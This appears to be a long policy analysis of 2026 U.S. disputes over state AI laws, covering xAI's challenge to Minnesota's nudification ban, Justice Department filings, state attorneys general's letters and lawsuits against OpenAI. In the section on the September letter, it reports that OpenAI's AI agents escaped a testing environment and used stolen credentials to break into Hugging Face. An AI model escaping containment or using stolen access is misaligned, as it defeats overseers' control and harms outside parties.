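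In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court required judges to consider a law's full range of uses before striking it down, so the mix of images that HF 1606 covers matters. Suppose AI tools would produce 1,000 images a week that fall under the law. If 950 were sexual images of people who never agreed to them and 50 were satire or pictures that adults made of themselves, a facial challenge would probably fail, though the creators of the 50 could still bring as-applied challenges. If 600 were harmless pictures of shirtless politicians and people in swimwear, xAI would have a much better case. This example is simplified, since judges do not just count images.

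Neither side had good data on how many lawful images the law would block. Minnesota pointed out that xAI gave no estimate. The state relied on a figure that about 95% of deepfakes are sexually explicit images of people who did not consent. But that figure describes deepfakes in general, and the law covers inner thighs, so it may reach many pictures that nobody would call explicit.

### The Justice Department's statement of interest

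The department filed its statement one day before the hearing on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*, the department agreed with Minnesota's goal of fighting sexual abuse imagery but objected to how the state had written the law. Most of its argument compared the law with two federal statutes: the PROTECT Act, which targets sexual images of children, and the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025.

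| Subject | Federal law, as the department described it | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A violator must act knowingly | A company is liable whether or not it knew |
| Consent | Covers images of adults who did not consent | No exception for consent |
| Public debate | Exempts matters of public concern | No such exception |
| Body parts | Narrower definition | Includes the breast and inner thigh |
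| Platforms' duty | Remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | Prevent users from creating it |

To illustrate how the two laws differ in the body parts they cover, the department wrote that Minnesota's would apply to "an artificially generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool", while federal law would not. The example, as Raw Story quotes it, leaves out that the man would have to be identifiable, that the picture would have to look real, and that the original would have to show him with his chest covered. The department also had to assume that a man's chest counts as a "breast" under Minnesota law, a reading the state's courts could reject.

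The comparison somewhat helps xAI's free speech argument. If a court applies strict scrutiny, Minnesota must show that no less restrictive law would work as well, and the federal statutes might qualify. But they mostly address images that already exist. The Take It Down Act punishes people who knowingly publish intimate images and makes platforms remove them, while HF 1606 tries to stop software from producing them. The Take It Down Act's narrower wording doesn't prove that it would prevent the same harm.

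The comparison with federal law is also not a good preemption argument. States may usually pass stricter laws than Congress does, and a company can obey both the federal law and HF 1606 by refusing to create the images and removing any that appear. The Next Web, Gizmodo and Mealey's' *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026) describe the comparison, but none reports a claim that federal law preempts HF 1606.

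The department also cited Trump's December 2025 order and its preference for one national standard over "50 discordant state ones". It warned that the country is in a race with its adversaries over AI, and that excessive state laws could "hinder American national and economic security". This is the least convincing part of the filing, because the order cannot override a state law and the accounts of the filing describe no evidence that a ban on realistic fake nudes would slow the development of important AI systems. xAI had told the court that it could turn off the image-editing feature selectively.

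The department took no position on whether the judge should grant the injunction. That made the filing less useful to xAI, since the judge had to consider delay and harm as well as the law's content. But the filing required very little of the department, which had no automatic right to join a free-speech case the way it had joined the Colorado case.

Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, the Task Force's vice chair, signed the statement. His signature and the reference to the order connect the filing to the Task Force more closely than anything in the Colorado case does. They don't prove the Task Force was involved, because Woodward also supervises most of the department's civil litigation. Neither The Next Web nor Raw Story attributes the filing to the Task Force.

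### Minnesota's defense

Ellison's office filed its main brief on August 14, four days before the federal statement, so it was responding to xAI, not the Justice Department. The brief still answers many of the objections the department later raised.

The state first objected to the timing. xAI had waited 81 days after Walz signed the law, while opponents of a Minnesota ban on prediction markets, due to take effect the same day as the nudification ban, had sued in May and June. One of those opponents was the United States, in *United States v. Minnesota*. The federal government was therefore willing to sue Minnesota in its own name in 2026, but it did not do so over AI, probably because a federal agency already regulates prediction markets under a statute, which gave the government a federal law to defend.

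The brief then argues that xAI has no free-speech rights at stake because its image generator, Grok Imagine, is a tool. On this view, the users were the ones speaking, and Minnesota was regulating what a product can do, as a state might ban lock picks. xAI had cited a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. The state replied that the newspaper in that case was itself a speaker.

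Minnesota also argued that xAI could not rely on its users' rights, because the company forbids them to make these images and has sued some who did. That does make xAI an awkward representative for those users, but a judge may well let it bring the claim. The overbreadth doctrine exists partly to let a business raise other people's rights, and xAI faces large penalties of its own if its safeguards fail.

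On the content of the law, the state's answers are uneven:

- **Consent:** An adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. The law only stops her from using a tool that other people widely misuse. This is a reasonable answer if the court applies the more lenient test for rules that do not target the content of speech, but weaker under strict scrutiny.
- **Satire:** The state said the law fully exempts parody, because it covers only images that people would believe are real. That protects an absurd picture but not a realistic one with a political point. The brief suggests making a satirical picture of a shirtless politician in Photoshop instead, which implies that the AI version might be illegal.
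- **Swimwear:** The state said its concern was with exposing what people had chosen to cover, not with nudity. A swimmer who poses in a Speedo has made that choice, but a clothed man whom an AI tool puts in a Speedo has not. This explains the law's breadth, but it also concedes that the law covers some pictures without nudity.
- **Other laws:** Takedown rules and criminal penalties apply only after someone has made the image. A victim may not know that it exists or who made it. The brief compares this approach to putting out buckets without fixing the leak.

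The last point is the state's best, because xAI's own numbers suggest that existing laws had not stopped people from making such images. Minnesota had more trouble showing that HF 1606 does not target content. Whether a tool violates the law depends on what the picture shows, and courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that depend on content. The state argued that the law would survive even that test.

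As a fallback, Minnesota asked the federal judge to let the Minnesota Supreme Court settle any doubt about the meaning of "intimate part," since that is a matter of state law. A narrow reading could exclude many of the odd examples, such as the shirtless man, without the judge having to strike down the law.

At the hearing on August 19, xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, suggested that legislators rewrite the law to focus on consent and distribution and to protect platforms that act in good faith. Janine Kimble, representing the state, answered that a ban in a company's terms of service was not enough. The same day, Ellison asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit, repeating the arguments about standing and free speech.

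### What the trial judge decided

Frank ruled for Minnesota twice, both times without deciding whether the law violates the First Amendment. On July 31 he refused to issue a temporary restraining order. In a two-page order, he noted that xAI had filed its motion nearly three months after the law was signed and three days before it took effect, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. He had asked the two sides to agree on a way to keep things as they were until a normal hearing, as Colorado and xAI had done in April, but they could not.

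He refused a preliminary injunction on September 4 for two main reasons. First, xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, and its delay, he wrote, "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). Second, he found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". Legislators had passed the law almost unanimously, and xAI did not dispute the harm that nudification causes.

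The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota, requires separate proof of irreparable harm even in free-speech cases. Losing some freedom of speech often counts as such harm, which might otherwise have led a court to look at the First Amendment first. The state's brief cites *Maixner v. Eidsness*, a 2026 decision in which the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction for lack of separate proof, without addressing who was likely to win.

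Frank therefore left the main constitutional disputes open: whether an image generator's output is xAI's speech, whether the law covers too many lawful images, and which level of scrutiny applies. MPR News (2026) reported that the state's motion to dismiss was still pending. Frank ruled against xAI for reasons that did not depend on the Justice Department's comparison with federal law, so he did not reject that comparison.

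*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reported that xAI had altered Grok in Minnesota before the ruling. This shows that the threat of penalties worked on at least one large company. It also supports xAI's claim that the law restricts lawful uses, if the company had to remove features that people used for ordinary edits.

### The appeals court's order

xAI appealed on the day it lost. Frank then refused to suspend the law during the appeal, again because of the delay and the lack of irreparable harm, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, reported on September 9.

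The Eighth Circuit disagreed and on October 2 granted xAI an injunction while the appeal continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report. xAI had told the court that it had not delayed and that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against making sexual images of real people. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

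The result was surprising because the same court had held a delay against a challenger in February. It upheld a refusal to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask for the block, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI waited less than three months and sued before the nudification ban took effect, so the judges may have seen its delay as much less serious.

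Courts usually decide whether to grant an injunction partly by considering who is likely to win, so the order is a modest sign that the judges took xAI's First Amendment argument seriously. They gave no reasons, so we can't infer more than that. There is also no basis for crediting the Justice Department with the order, since it had not asked any court to block the law when it filed its statement in August.

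The appeals court may have blocked the law only for xAI, though news reports describe the whole law as on hold. xAI had asked Frank to stop Minnesota from enforcing it "against xAI". If the appeals court granted only that request, the state could still enforce the law against other nudification apps. Unlike Grok, many of those apps have no other purpose and would have a much weaker free-speech case.

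### Whether the filing broke a promise on child safety

The order's child-safety exception limits only what the White House may recommend to Congress, so the department was free to criticize HF 1606. But the administration's March recommendations had given states reason to expect restraint. The recommendations would have let states keep general laws that protect children, and Minnesota's legislators and attorney general had presented HF 1606 partly as such a law.

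The reported objections concerned adults and companies' knowledge of violations. The department defended the freedom to make an image of oneself and to comment on matters of public concern, and it supported the goal of stopping sexual abuse imagery. It could therefore say it was criticizing a restriction on adults' speech in a law that also protects children.

That distinction is harder to maintain in this lawsuit, because xAI challenged the whole law. If xAI wins in full, Minnesota will lose a tool against companies whose software makes sexual images of children, although federal and state criminal laws against the images themselves will remain. The department could have urged the judge to leave the law in force for images of children, but the accounts of its statement mention no such request. The filing is consistent with the order's text but fits poorly with the administration's assurances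 about child safety.

Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*, asked whether the department was protecting national security or doing a favor for Musk, whom he called Trump's biggest donor. The department had now supported xAI in both of its filings over state AI laws, which makes the suspicion understandable but does not prove it. Klasfeld also noted that the Minnesota branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and the free-speech group FIRE had concerns about the law's reach. The law has no exception for consent or political satire, so a group could have such concerns without any connection to Musk.

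## How states, parties and companies responded

Most Democrats who spoke publicly about Trump's order opposed it, while Republicans disagreed about whether states should wait for Congress to act. Several of the largest technology companies wanted a national standard, and xAI sued three states.

### The case for one national policy

Sacks was the order's most prominent defender. In December 2025 he wrote on X that the order would give Washington "the tools necessary" to fight the worst state rules, CBS News reported. His main and often repeated argument is that the AI industry cannot thrive under a patchwork of state laws, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

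A patchwork of state laws is hardest on start-ups because studying and following a law costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If each state's rules cost $50,000 a year to follow, a company selling in ten states with different rules would spend $500,000 a year. That would be a quarter of the budget of a start-up that spends $2 million a year, but 0.05% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion.

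The complaint fits California's training-data law, which covers companies of any size, much better than it fits the frontier laws, whose heaviest requirements apply to almost no start-ups.

Trump himself emphasized China. He argued that the country could not risk letting states burden an industry that is spending trillions of dollars and driving the economy, according to Levy's (2026) Associated Press survey of state legislation, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*. The risk would be greatest if a state made companies delay or retrain their models, but no state has claimed the power to block a release.

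Supporters also objected that one large state could set policy for the whole country. A developer may build a single model for the whole country to satisfy California law, and Texans can't vote in California's elections. Evans and Langworthy made this argument about New York in their February letter to the Commerce Department. It is a good argument for a federal law but a weaker one for the order, which contains no national rules to replace California's.

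### The case for the states

Opponents most often replied that Congress had not acted. "If the federal government fails to act, [states] can act," California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Bloomberg in March 2026, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026). DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, gave the same reason for wanting his state to pass its own law.

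State officials also defended their traditional role in protecting consumers. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. New York's Letitia James, a Democrat, led the effort with colleagues from North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The Utah and New Hampshire attorneys general are Republicans.

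Harm to children was the argument that most easily won support from both parties. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said in February that he did not object to companies developing models to compete with China, but would get involved once they sold "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". His distinction is a good answer to Trump's argument about China, because a state can restrict what a chatbot says to a 13-year-old without slowing research on new models.

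White House officials said they supported safeguards for children but that the rules should ultimately come from the federal government, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about what should happen until federal rules were in place.

### The Utah bill and the split among Republicans

Republicans disagreed most sharply over HB 286, a Utah bill by state Representative Doug Fiefia. It would have required large AI companies to assess catastrophic risks and harms to children, publish safety and child protection plans, and report incidents to the state's AI policy office. It would also have protected whistleblowers.

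Fiefia told KUER that the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had inspired the bill. Raine's family has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

On February 12 the White House sent Utah a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Officials wrote that they were "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", but they gave no specific objection. Axios made the dispute public three days later in *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026). Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not specify them.

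Conservatives outside Utah defended the bill. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has strongly supported Trump, accused Sacks of inconsistency, saying Sacks had pushed to loosen limits on selling Nvidia's AI chips to China, which Toscano considered a far greater security risk than Fiefia's bill. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, called the bill "measured" and noted that it would not let private citizens sue.

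On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to the law firm Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They wrote that state action was "fully consistent with conservative principles", as quoted in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

Other Republicans agreed with the White House. Florida House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to take up DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights", which would have given parents control over their children's use of companion chatbots. The state Senate had passed it, but Perez said the federal government should be in charge of AI. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who sponsored Texas's broad AI law, took a middle position. He said his law fitted the White House's approach because it banned particular abuses rather than things AI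 might do in theory.

Congressional Republicans were divided too, as the dispute between Cruz and Blackburn over the 2025 moratorium had shown.

Republican attorneys general usually support the administration. Gibson Dunn reviewed 70 lawsuits and found that 25 of the 27 Republican attorneys general had joined at least one filing in support of the administration's policies. But many have sided with Democrats on preserving state laws that protect children online.

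In February, 40 attorneys general asked Congress to pass the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act and reject the House version, which would preempt state laws on the subject. Ohio and Tennessee, both with Republican attorneys general, were among the four states leading the effort (NAAG, *40 State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Congress*, 2026). Three months later, 44 attorneys general opposed another House bill, the KIDS Act, and asked for stronger protections (NAAG, *Bipartisan Coalition Opposes KIDS Act, H.R. 7757, Calls for Stronger Online Protections*, 2026). These letters were about online services in general, so they are only indirect evidence of the signers' views on Trump's order.

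### Where Democrats disagreed

Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts led a group of Senate Democrats who introduced a bill in December 2025 to block the order. He called the order an "illegal power grab" and said he was confident that courts would strike it down.

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, was the most notable exception among Democrats. He had publicly supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans proposed in 2025, while his attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Polis had long had doubts about his state's law on algorithmic discrimination, and he may have supported the moratorium partly because it would have suspended that law without another fight in the legislature.

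In a letter to Congress about the moratorium (*Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*), Weiser wrote that Congress could appropriately preempt state rules with a strong federal law that state attorneys general could enforce. The two Colorado Democrats therefore disagreed mainly about whether federal protections had to come before preemption.

Representative Lori Trahan also accepted some preemption when she sponsored the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte. But on November 19 she called for the bill to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

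### Companies, investors and advocacy groups

Insurance Journal reported that by December 2025 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had called for national AI standards to replace differing state rules. Trade groups such as CCIA also complained about the differing rules. A company's support for a single standard does not necessarily mean it supported the executive order.

The companies also differed in how they dealt with the states. xAI sued California, Colorado and Minnesota. OpenAI was more conciliatory, even after eight states sued it in October. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it wanted to work with states on "pragmatic AI policies" for the whole industry (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). He was responding to a lawsuit, so his tone may be weak evidence of how OpenAI would lobby Congress.

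Senior people at the leading AI developers had begun to ask for more oversight of their own industry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that safety had to limit how far companies scale up AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that international coordination "will require government support". *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reports that state attorneys general quoted both men in a September letter to Congress. Their statements make it harder to argue that safety rules are merely needless bureaucracy, though neither was about state laws.

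Advocacy groups were the order's most persistent critics. Four days after Trump signed the order, Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. EPIC made a similar argument against the FTC's proposal in July.

News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill* reported that the parents' group ParentsRISE! urged Utah's governor and legislative leaders to move HB 286 forward and called the bill "the bare minimum". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, accused Sacks of a "maximalist approach" to banning state laws, according to the group's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*.

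### Whether the threat deterred legislators

States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the AP. This suggests that the order did not frighten states in general. By Brennen's count, states had enacted more than two-thirds as many AI laws by July 1 as in all of 2025. That rules out a collapse, but it does not show whether the pace rose or fell, because many legislatures finish most of their work by summer.

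The results in individual states varied much more:

| State | Measure | Result by mid-2026 | Evidence of federal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Safety and child protection plans for large developers (HB 286) | Failed | White House memo, though the bill had already stalled |
| Florida | DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights" | Passed the Senate, blocked in the House | The speaker cited Trump's position |
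| Ohio | Ban on legal personhood for AI | Sponsor was rewriting it in March | Sponsor planned to ask for White House input later |
| Oklahoma | Three bills on AI personhood, government use and chatbots for minors | Passed the House, died in the Senate | None; the sponsor said many bills stalled there |
| Illinois | Safety rules and outside audits for frontier developers | Passed almost unanimously; later became law | None |
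| Connecticut | Rules on companion chatbots, AI in hiring and labels for AI content | Enacted | None |

Florida is the clearest case of deterrence, because the man who blocked the bill cited federal policy as his reason. He may have had other reasons, but Trump's position at least gave him a public justification.

Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had created enough confusion to "doom" the state's HB 286. But according to KUER, the bill had received a favorable recommendation in late January and stopped moving at the beginning of February, before the date on the memo. The White House may have privately objected before then. If it didn't, the memo probably made a stalled bill impossible to revive.

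Oklahoma's experience suggests that some state AI bills fail for reasons other than White House pressure. State Representative Cody Maynard said his bills did not regulate how businesses use AI, and he did not think they conflicted with Trump's order, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). An earlier Oklahoma bill on election deepfakes did not get a committee hearing in 2025. The state did enact a law in May requiring teachers to review AI-generated material before using it in class.

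Other Republican-led states also passed laws. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska restricted chatbots, and Indiana limited the use of automated systems to decide health claims. Bloomberg Government reported in March that Utah's legislature had adjourned without passing any of the AI bills it had debated, but Levy's June survey lists Utah among the states that now require developers to embed data identifying AI-generated content. The survey is probably right, since Levy had three more months to check which bills became law.

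Levy also wrote, mistakenly, that the White House had given no sign of going to court over a state AI law. The Justice Department had joined xAI's case against Colorado in April. The mistake does not affect his account of what legislatures did.

In Democratic-led states, the threat had little visible effect. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's frontier law, told the AP, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Colorado weakened its law, but Polis and other leaders had wanted to do that before Trump signed the order. Levy found that legislators elsewhere had also turned to narrower bills after governors vetoed or otherwise blocked broad ones, so a narrow bill in 2026 is not good evidence of federal pressure.

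Federal pressure seems to have stopped or slowed a few bills in Republican-led states. The Task Force played at most an indirect part, because it can challenge laws but not bills, and the White House itself applied the pressure in Utah. The expected list of "onerous" laws probably made some legislators more cautious, as Axios reported in March.

### The September letter from 26 attorneys general

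Complaints about federal inaction on AI became more urgent after an incident in July. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, reported an attack by an unknown party on July 16. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its own AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face.

Republican attorneys general responded first. On August 3, Iowa's Brenna Bird announced that she was leading 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). The states told the company to preserve its records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests.

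On September 24 a larger group released a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress. James led the 26 signers, who represented 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. They asked for expert federal oversight of safety testing, government investigations of AI incidents with the findings made public, and international cooperation to control the pace of AI development. They also asked for a ban on preemption and full authority to enforce the federal rules themselves, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

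Keith Ellison, who was then defending Minnesota's nudification ban against xAI, put those last two demands at the top of his announcement, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General, 2026). Weiser also signed the letter, although he had earlier been willing to give up state rules in exchange for a strong federal law. He may have changed his mind, or he may have accepted a firmer position to join the group.

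AI companies wanted federal rules to replace state rules, while the attorneys general wanted both. Under the attorneys general's approach, a frontier developer could have to meet federal requirements in addition to those of California, New York and Illinois.

Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond appears to have been the only Republican state attorney general to sign the September letter, and his state was the only one to join both letters. The September letter drew far less Republican support than the earlier letters against preemption. But it also asked for sweeping federal regulation, which a Republican could oppose while still wanting to keep state laws, so the drop in support is weak evidence that Republican attorneys general had come to share Trump's view.

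### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in their own state courts. All are Republicans except Arizona's Kris Mayes, a Democrat. The lawsuits rely mainly on general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, as Zweifel-Keegan explains.

The states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while hiding known risks. Arizona alleges that OpenAI made false statements about ChatGPT's safety and suitability for teenagers, and that it concealed design choices, such as excessive agreeableness, that make users dependent on the chatbot. Arizona also alleges that OpenAI hid hacking by AI agents that escaped from its tests. Arkansas added claims for negligence and defective design, and Montana used its privacy law. OpenAI said ChatGPT already has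 protections for teenagers and that it would keep improving them.

Florida and California, two states with very different politics, each sued OpenAI. Florida's Republican attorney general sued on June 1 and also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). The state sued even though Perez had stopped an AI bill there in March. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and being a public nuisance, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

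The Task Force would find these cases much harder to attack than a new AI statute. Its job is to challenge "State AI laws", and a ban on deceiving customers also applies to a toy maker that lies about choking hazards. The department could argue that the undefined term covers such bans, but it would then be attacking laws that Republican-led states use against businesses of every kind. The White House had also said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers, according to Levy.

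Preemption and free speech arguments are weaker against a ban on misleading sales claims, and the Commerce Clause does little to protect a company that makes false promises to a state's residents. On the day of the eight lawsuits, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The Justice Department would have trouble arguing that states were obstructing federal policy by asking about much the same things.

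The states also have a procedural advantage. In Colorado and Minnesota, xAI chose to sue in federal court, where the department could support it. But OpenAI is a defendant in state courts, and a company usually can't move a state-law case to federal court just by arguing that federal law protects it. The department could still file a statement of interest, but a win in one state would not end the other cases.

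The states' requested remedies are easier to challenge than their claims. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that, besides penalties and stronger protections for users, some states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models until OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. If an Iowa judge ordered OpenAI to stop training a model in another state, the order would regulate the industry beyond Iowa. The Justice Department could object to such an order under the Commerce Clause without defending anything OpenAI told its customers.

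## September to December 2026: the Justice Department's position at the end of the year

### Blanche on new AI laws

Attorney General Todd Blanche opposed new AI laws in September 2026, saying "We don't need it," according to *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (Charles, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall. He pointed to existing regulations and favored cautious enforcement.

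The report appeared on September 29, five days after 26 attorneys general asked Congress for federal oversight of AI safety testing and a ban on preemption. Blanche took nearly the opposite view, though there is no sign that he was replying to them. Senate talks on trading preemption for federal safety rules had also just stalled.

Blanche's position is awkward for the department's campaign against state AI laws. Trump's order asked Congress for a national standard, and without one federal lawyers have little to base a preemption claim on. Blanche may have meant only that companies need no new restrictions, which would still allow a statute limiting what states can do. But Democrats were unlikely to vote for preemption without new safety rules in return.

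State attorneys general also rely on existing law. Two weeks later, eight of them sued OpenAI, mainly under general consumer protection statutes. Blanche's argument might persuade a legislature not to pass an AI law, but it gives a judge no reason to strike down one that has passed.

### The November task force

On November 5 the department announced a second AI group, the Super Intelligence Task Force, or DOJ-SITF. Trump wants people to call AI "super intelligence," according to the Polish news report *USA chcą kontrolować superinteligencję. Jednostka do walki z przestępczością*, from Geekweek Interia. The group's work therefore covers ordinary AI systems as well as hypothetical ones that outperform people.

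*Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (J News Network, 2026), an automated summary of the department's press release, lists the expected offenders, including foreign governments and the groups they sponsor, international criminal organizations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful conduct.

The group coordinates prosecutors and investigators across the country and can run or supervise criminal cases. It also enforces civil law against misuse of AI and settles overlaps between offices, according to Geekweek Interia. For example, if prosecutors in Ohio and Texas were investigating the same AI-run scam, the group could help decide who takes the case. Its other tasks are to write guidance on prosecuting AI crimes, assess whether companies have adequate safeguards, and advise on future regulation so that it does not overburden American companies.

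Its leaders are Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who was vice chair of the January Task Force, and Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general. They are also the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group that Trump announced on October 4.

Trump put the FTC's chairman in charge of that force alongside Jay Clayton, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports four leaders in all and notes that Trump did not specify the force's powers. The force had adopted a charter by October 15, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). It then told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

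The FTC chairman's role connects the White House force to the dispute with the states, because his agency has proposed that federal law overrides state rules that make AI models less accurate. Woodward now has a regular channel to an official who is developing a preemption argument that the Justice Department could use in court. The announced aims are more general, though. Trump said the White House force would coordinate federal efforts to keep the US ahead in AI, and the Justice Department presented its own group as a way to stop misuse.

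### What happened to the January Task Force

Geekweek Interia reports that the new group absorbed the AI Litigation Task Force created in January 2026, taking over its duties, staff, records and ongoing work. This foreign news report is the only source for the claim, since J News Network's summary of the press release does not mention the January task force. But the detail about staff and records is specific enough to suggest that it comes from the department's founding memo. If the report is right, the task force no longer exists as a separate body, and a group with many other duties is now responsible for challenging state AI laws.

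The two groups differ most in their intended targets. Bondi's task force was set up to challenge states, and AI companies stood to benefit. The November group prosecutes or sues those who misuse AI, who may include AI companies. Woodward could support a developer against a state in one case while his staff investigates the same developer in another.

Blanche chaired the January Task Force but has no formal position in the new group, although Woodward and Weiss both work under him.

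The merger is hard to reconcile with Trump's order, which requires a task force whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws. The department might answer that it has kept a unit with that single job inside the larger group. No state could sue to enforce the requirement, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A state could raise the point only in a dispute over money. If an agency withheld a grant because of a challenge by the new group, the state could argue that the order's condition covers only laws challenged by the original Task Force.

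### The December guidance for companies

On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) released the new group's first major publication, guidance on corporate crime for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A compliance program is a company's internal system for preventing and catching violations of the law, and prosecutors consider its quality when they decide whether to bring charges.

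According to Smalley (2026) in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, the nine-page memo says companies should be ready to explain what their AI systems are authorized to do, how they track risks, and how managers learn about and respond to incidents. Instructing a system to "follow the law" isn't enough by itself. Unplanned behavior by an AI system doesn't automatically make its owner a criminal, but willful blindness to a problem can count against the company.

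A bank's AI agent could start opening accounts that customers never requested. Prosecutors might still credit the bank's compliance program if the bank had limited the agent's permissions, noticed the problem within a day and reported it. The bank would be in a much worse position if its managers had ignored weeks of complaints.

The memo does little for the campaign against state laws. The department wrote that the memo "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular method of testing or record-keeping. It also said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI. Because the guidance imposes no duties that could conflict with state law, the department could not plausibly cite it as a source of preemption.

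In November, Weiss said the department had a responsibility to "harden regular reporting on SI risk and response", and in December he praised companies that "welcome independent testing". States might quote these statements to defend their own laws. California and New York require large developers to report serious incidents, and Illinois requires outside audits. Federal lawyers could still argue that a state shouldn't make these practices mandatory, but they would have trouble calling them pointless.

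Smalley links the guidance to a backlash from the public and some Republican lawmakers against the administration's hands-off approach to AI. The department was responding by enforcing old laws, as Blanche had proposed in September.

### The federal filings of 2026

As of December 5, 2026, the known federal court filings against state AI laws were these two:

| Date | Law | Form | Argument | Result |
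|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 24 | Colorado SB 24-205, on algorithmic discrimination | Intervention in xAI's lawsuit | The law violates equal protection by pushing companies to balance results by race and sex, and by exempting diversity efforts | Judge let the department join the same day; the parties agreed to pause enforcement; Colorado replaced the law in May; no ruling on the argument |
| August 18 | Minnesota HF 1606, on AI "nudification" | Statement of interest in xAI's lawsuit | The law is much broader than federal statutes on sexual images and lacks their exceptions | Trial judge refused an injunction on September 4; appeals court granted one during the appeal on October 2; no ruling on the argument |

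The department started neither case. The table could omit a brief the department filed in a private lawsuit, since such filings often attract little attention. It is less likely to omit a lawsuit by the United States against a state, because the department usually announces those.

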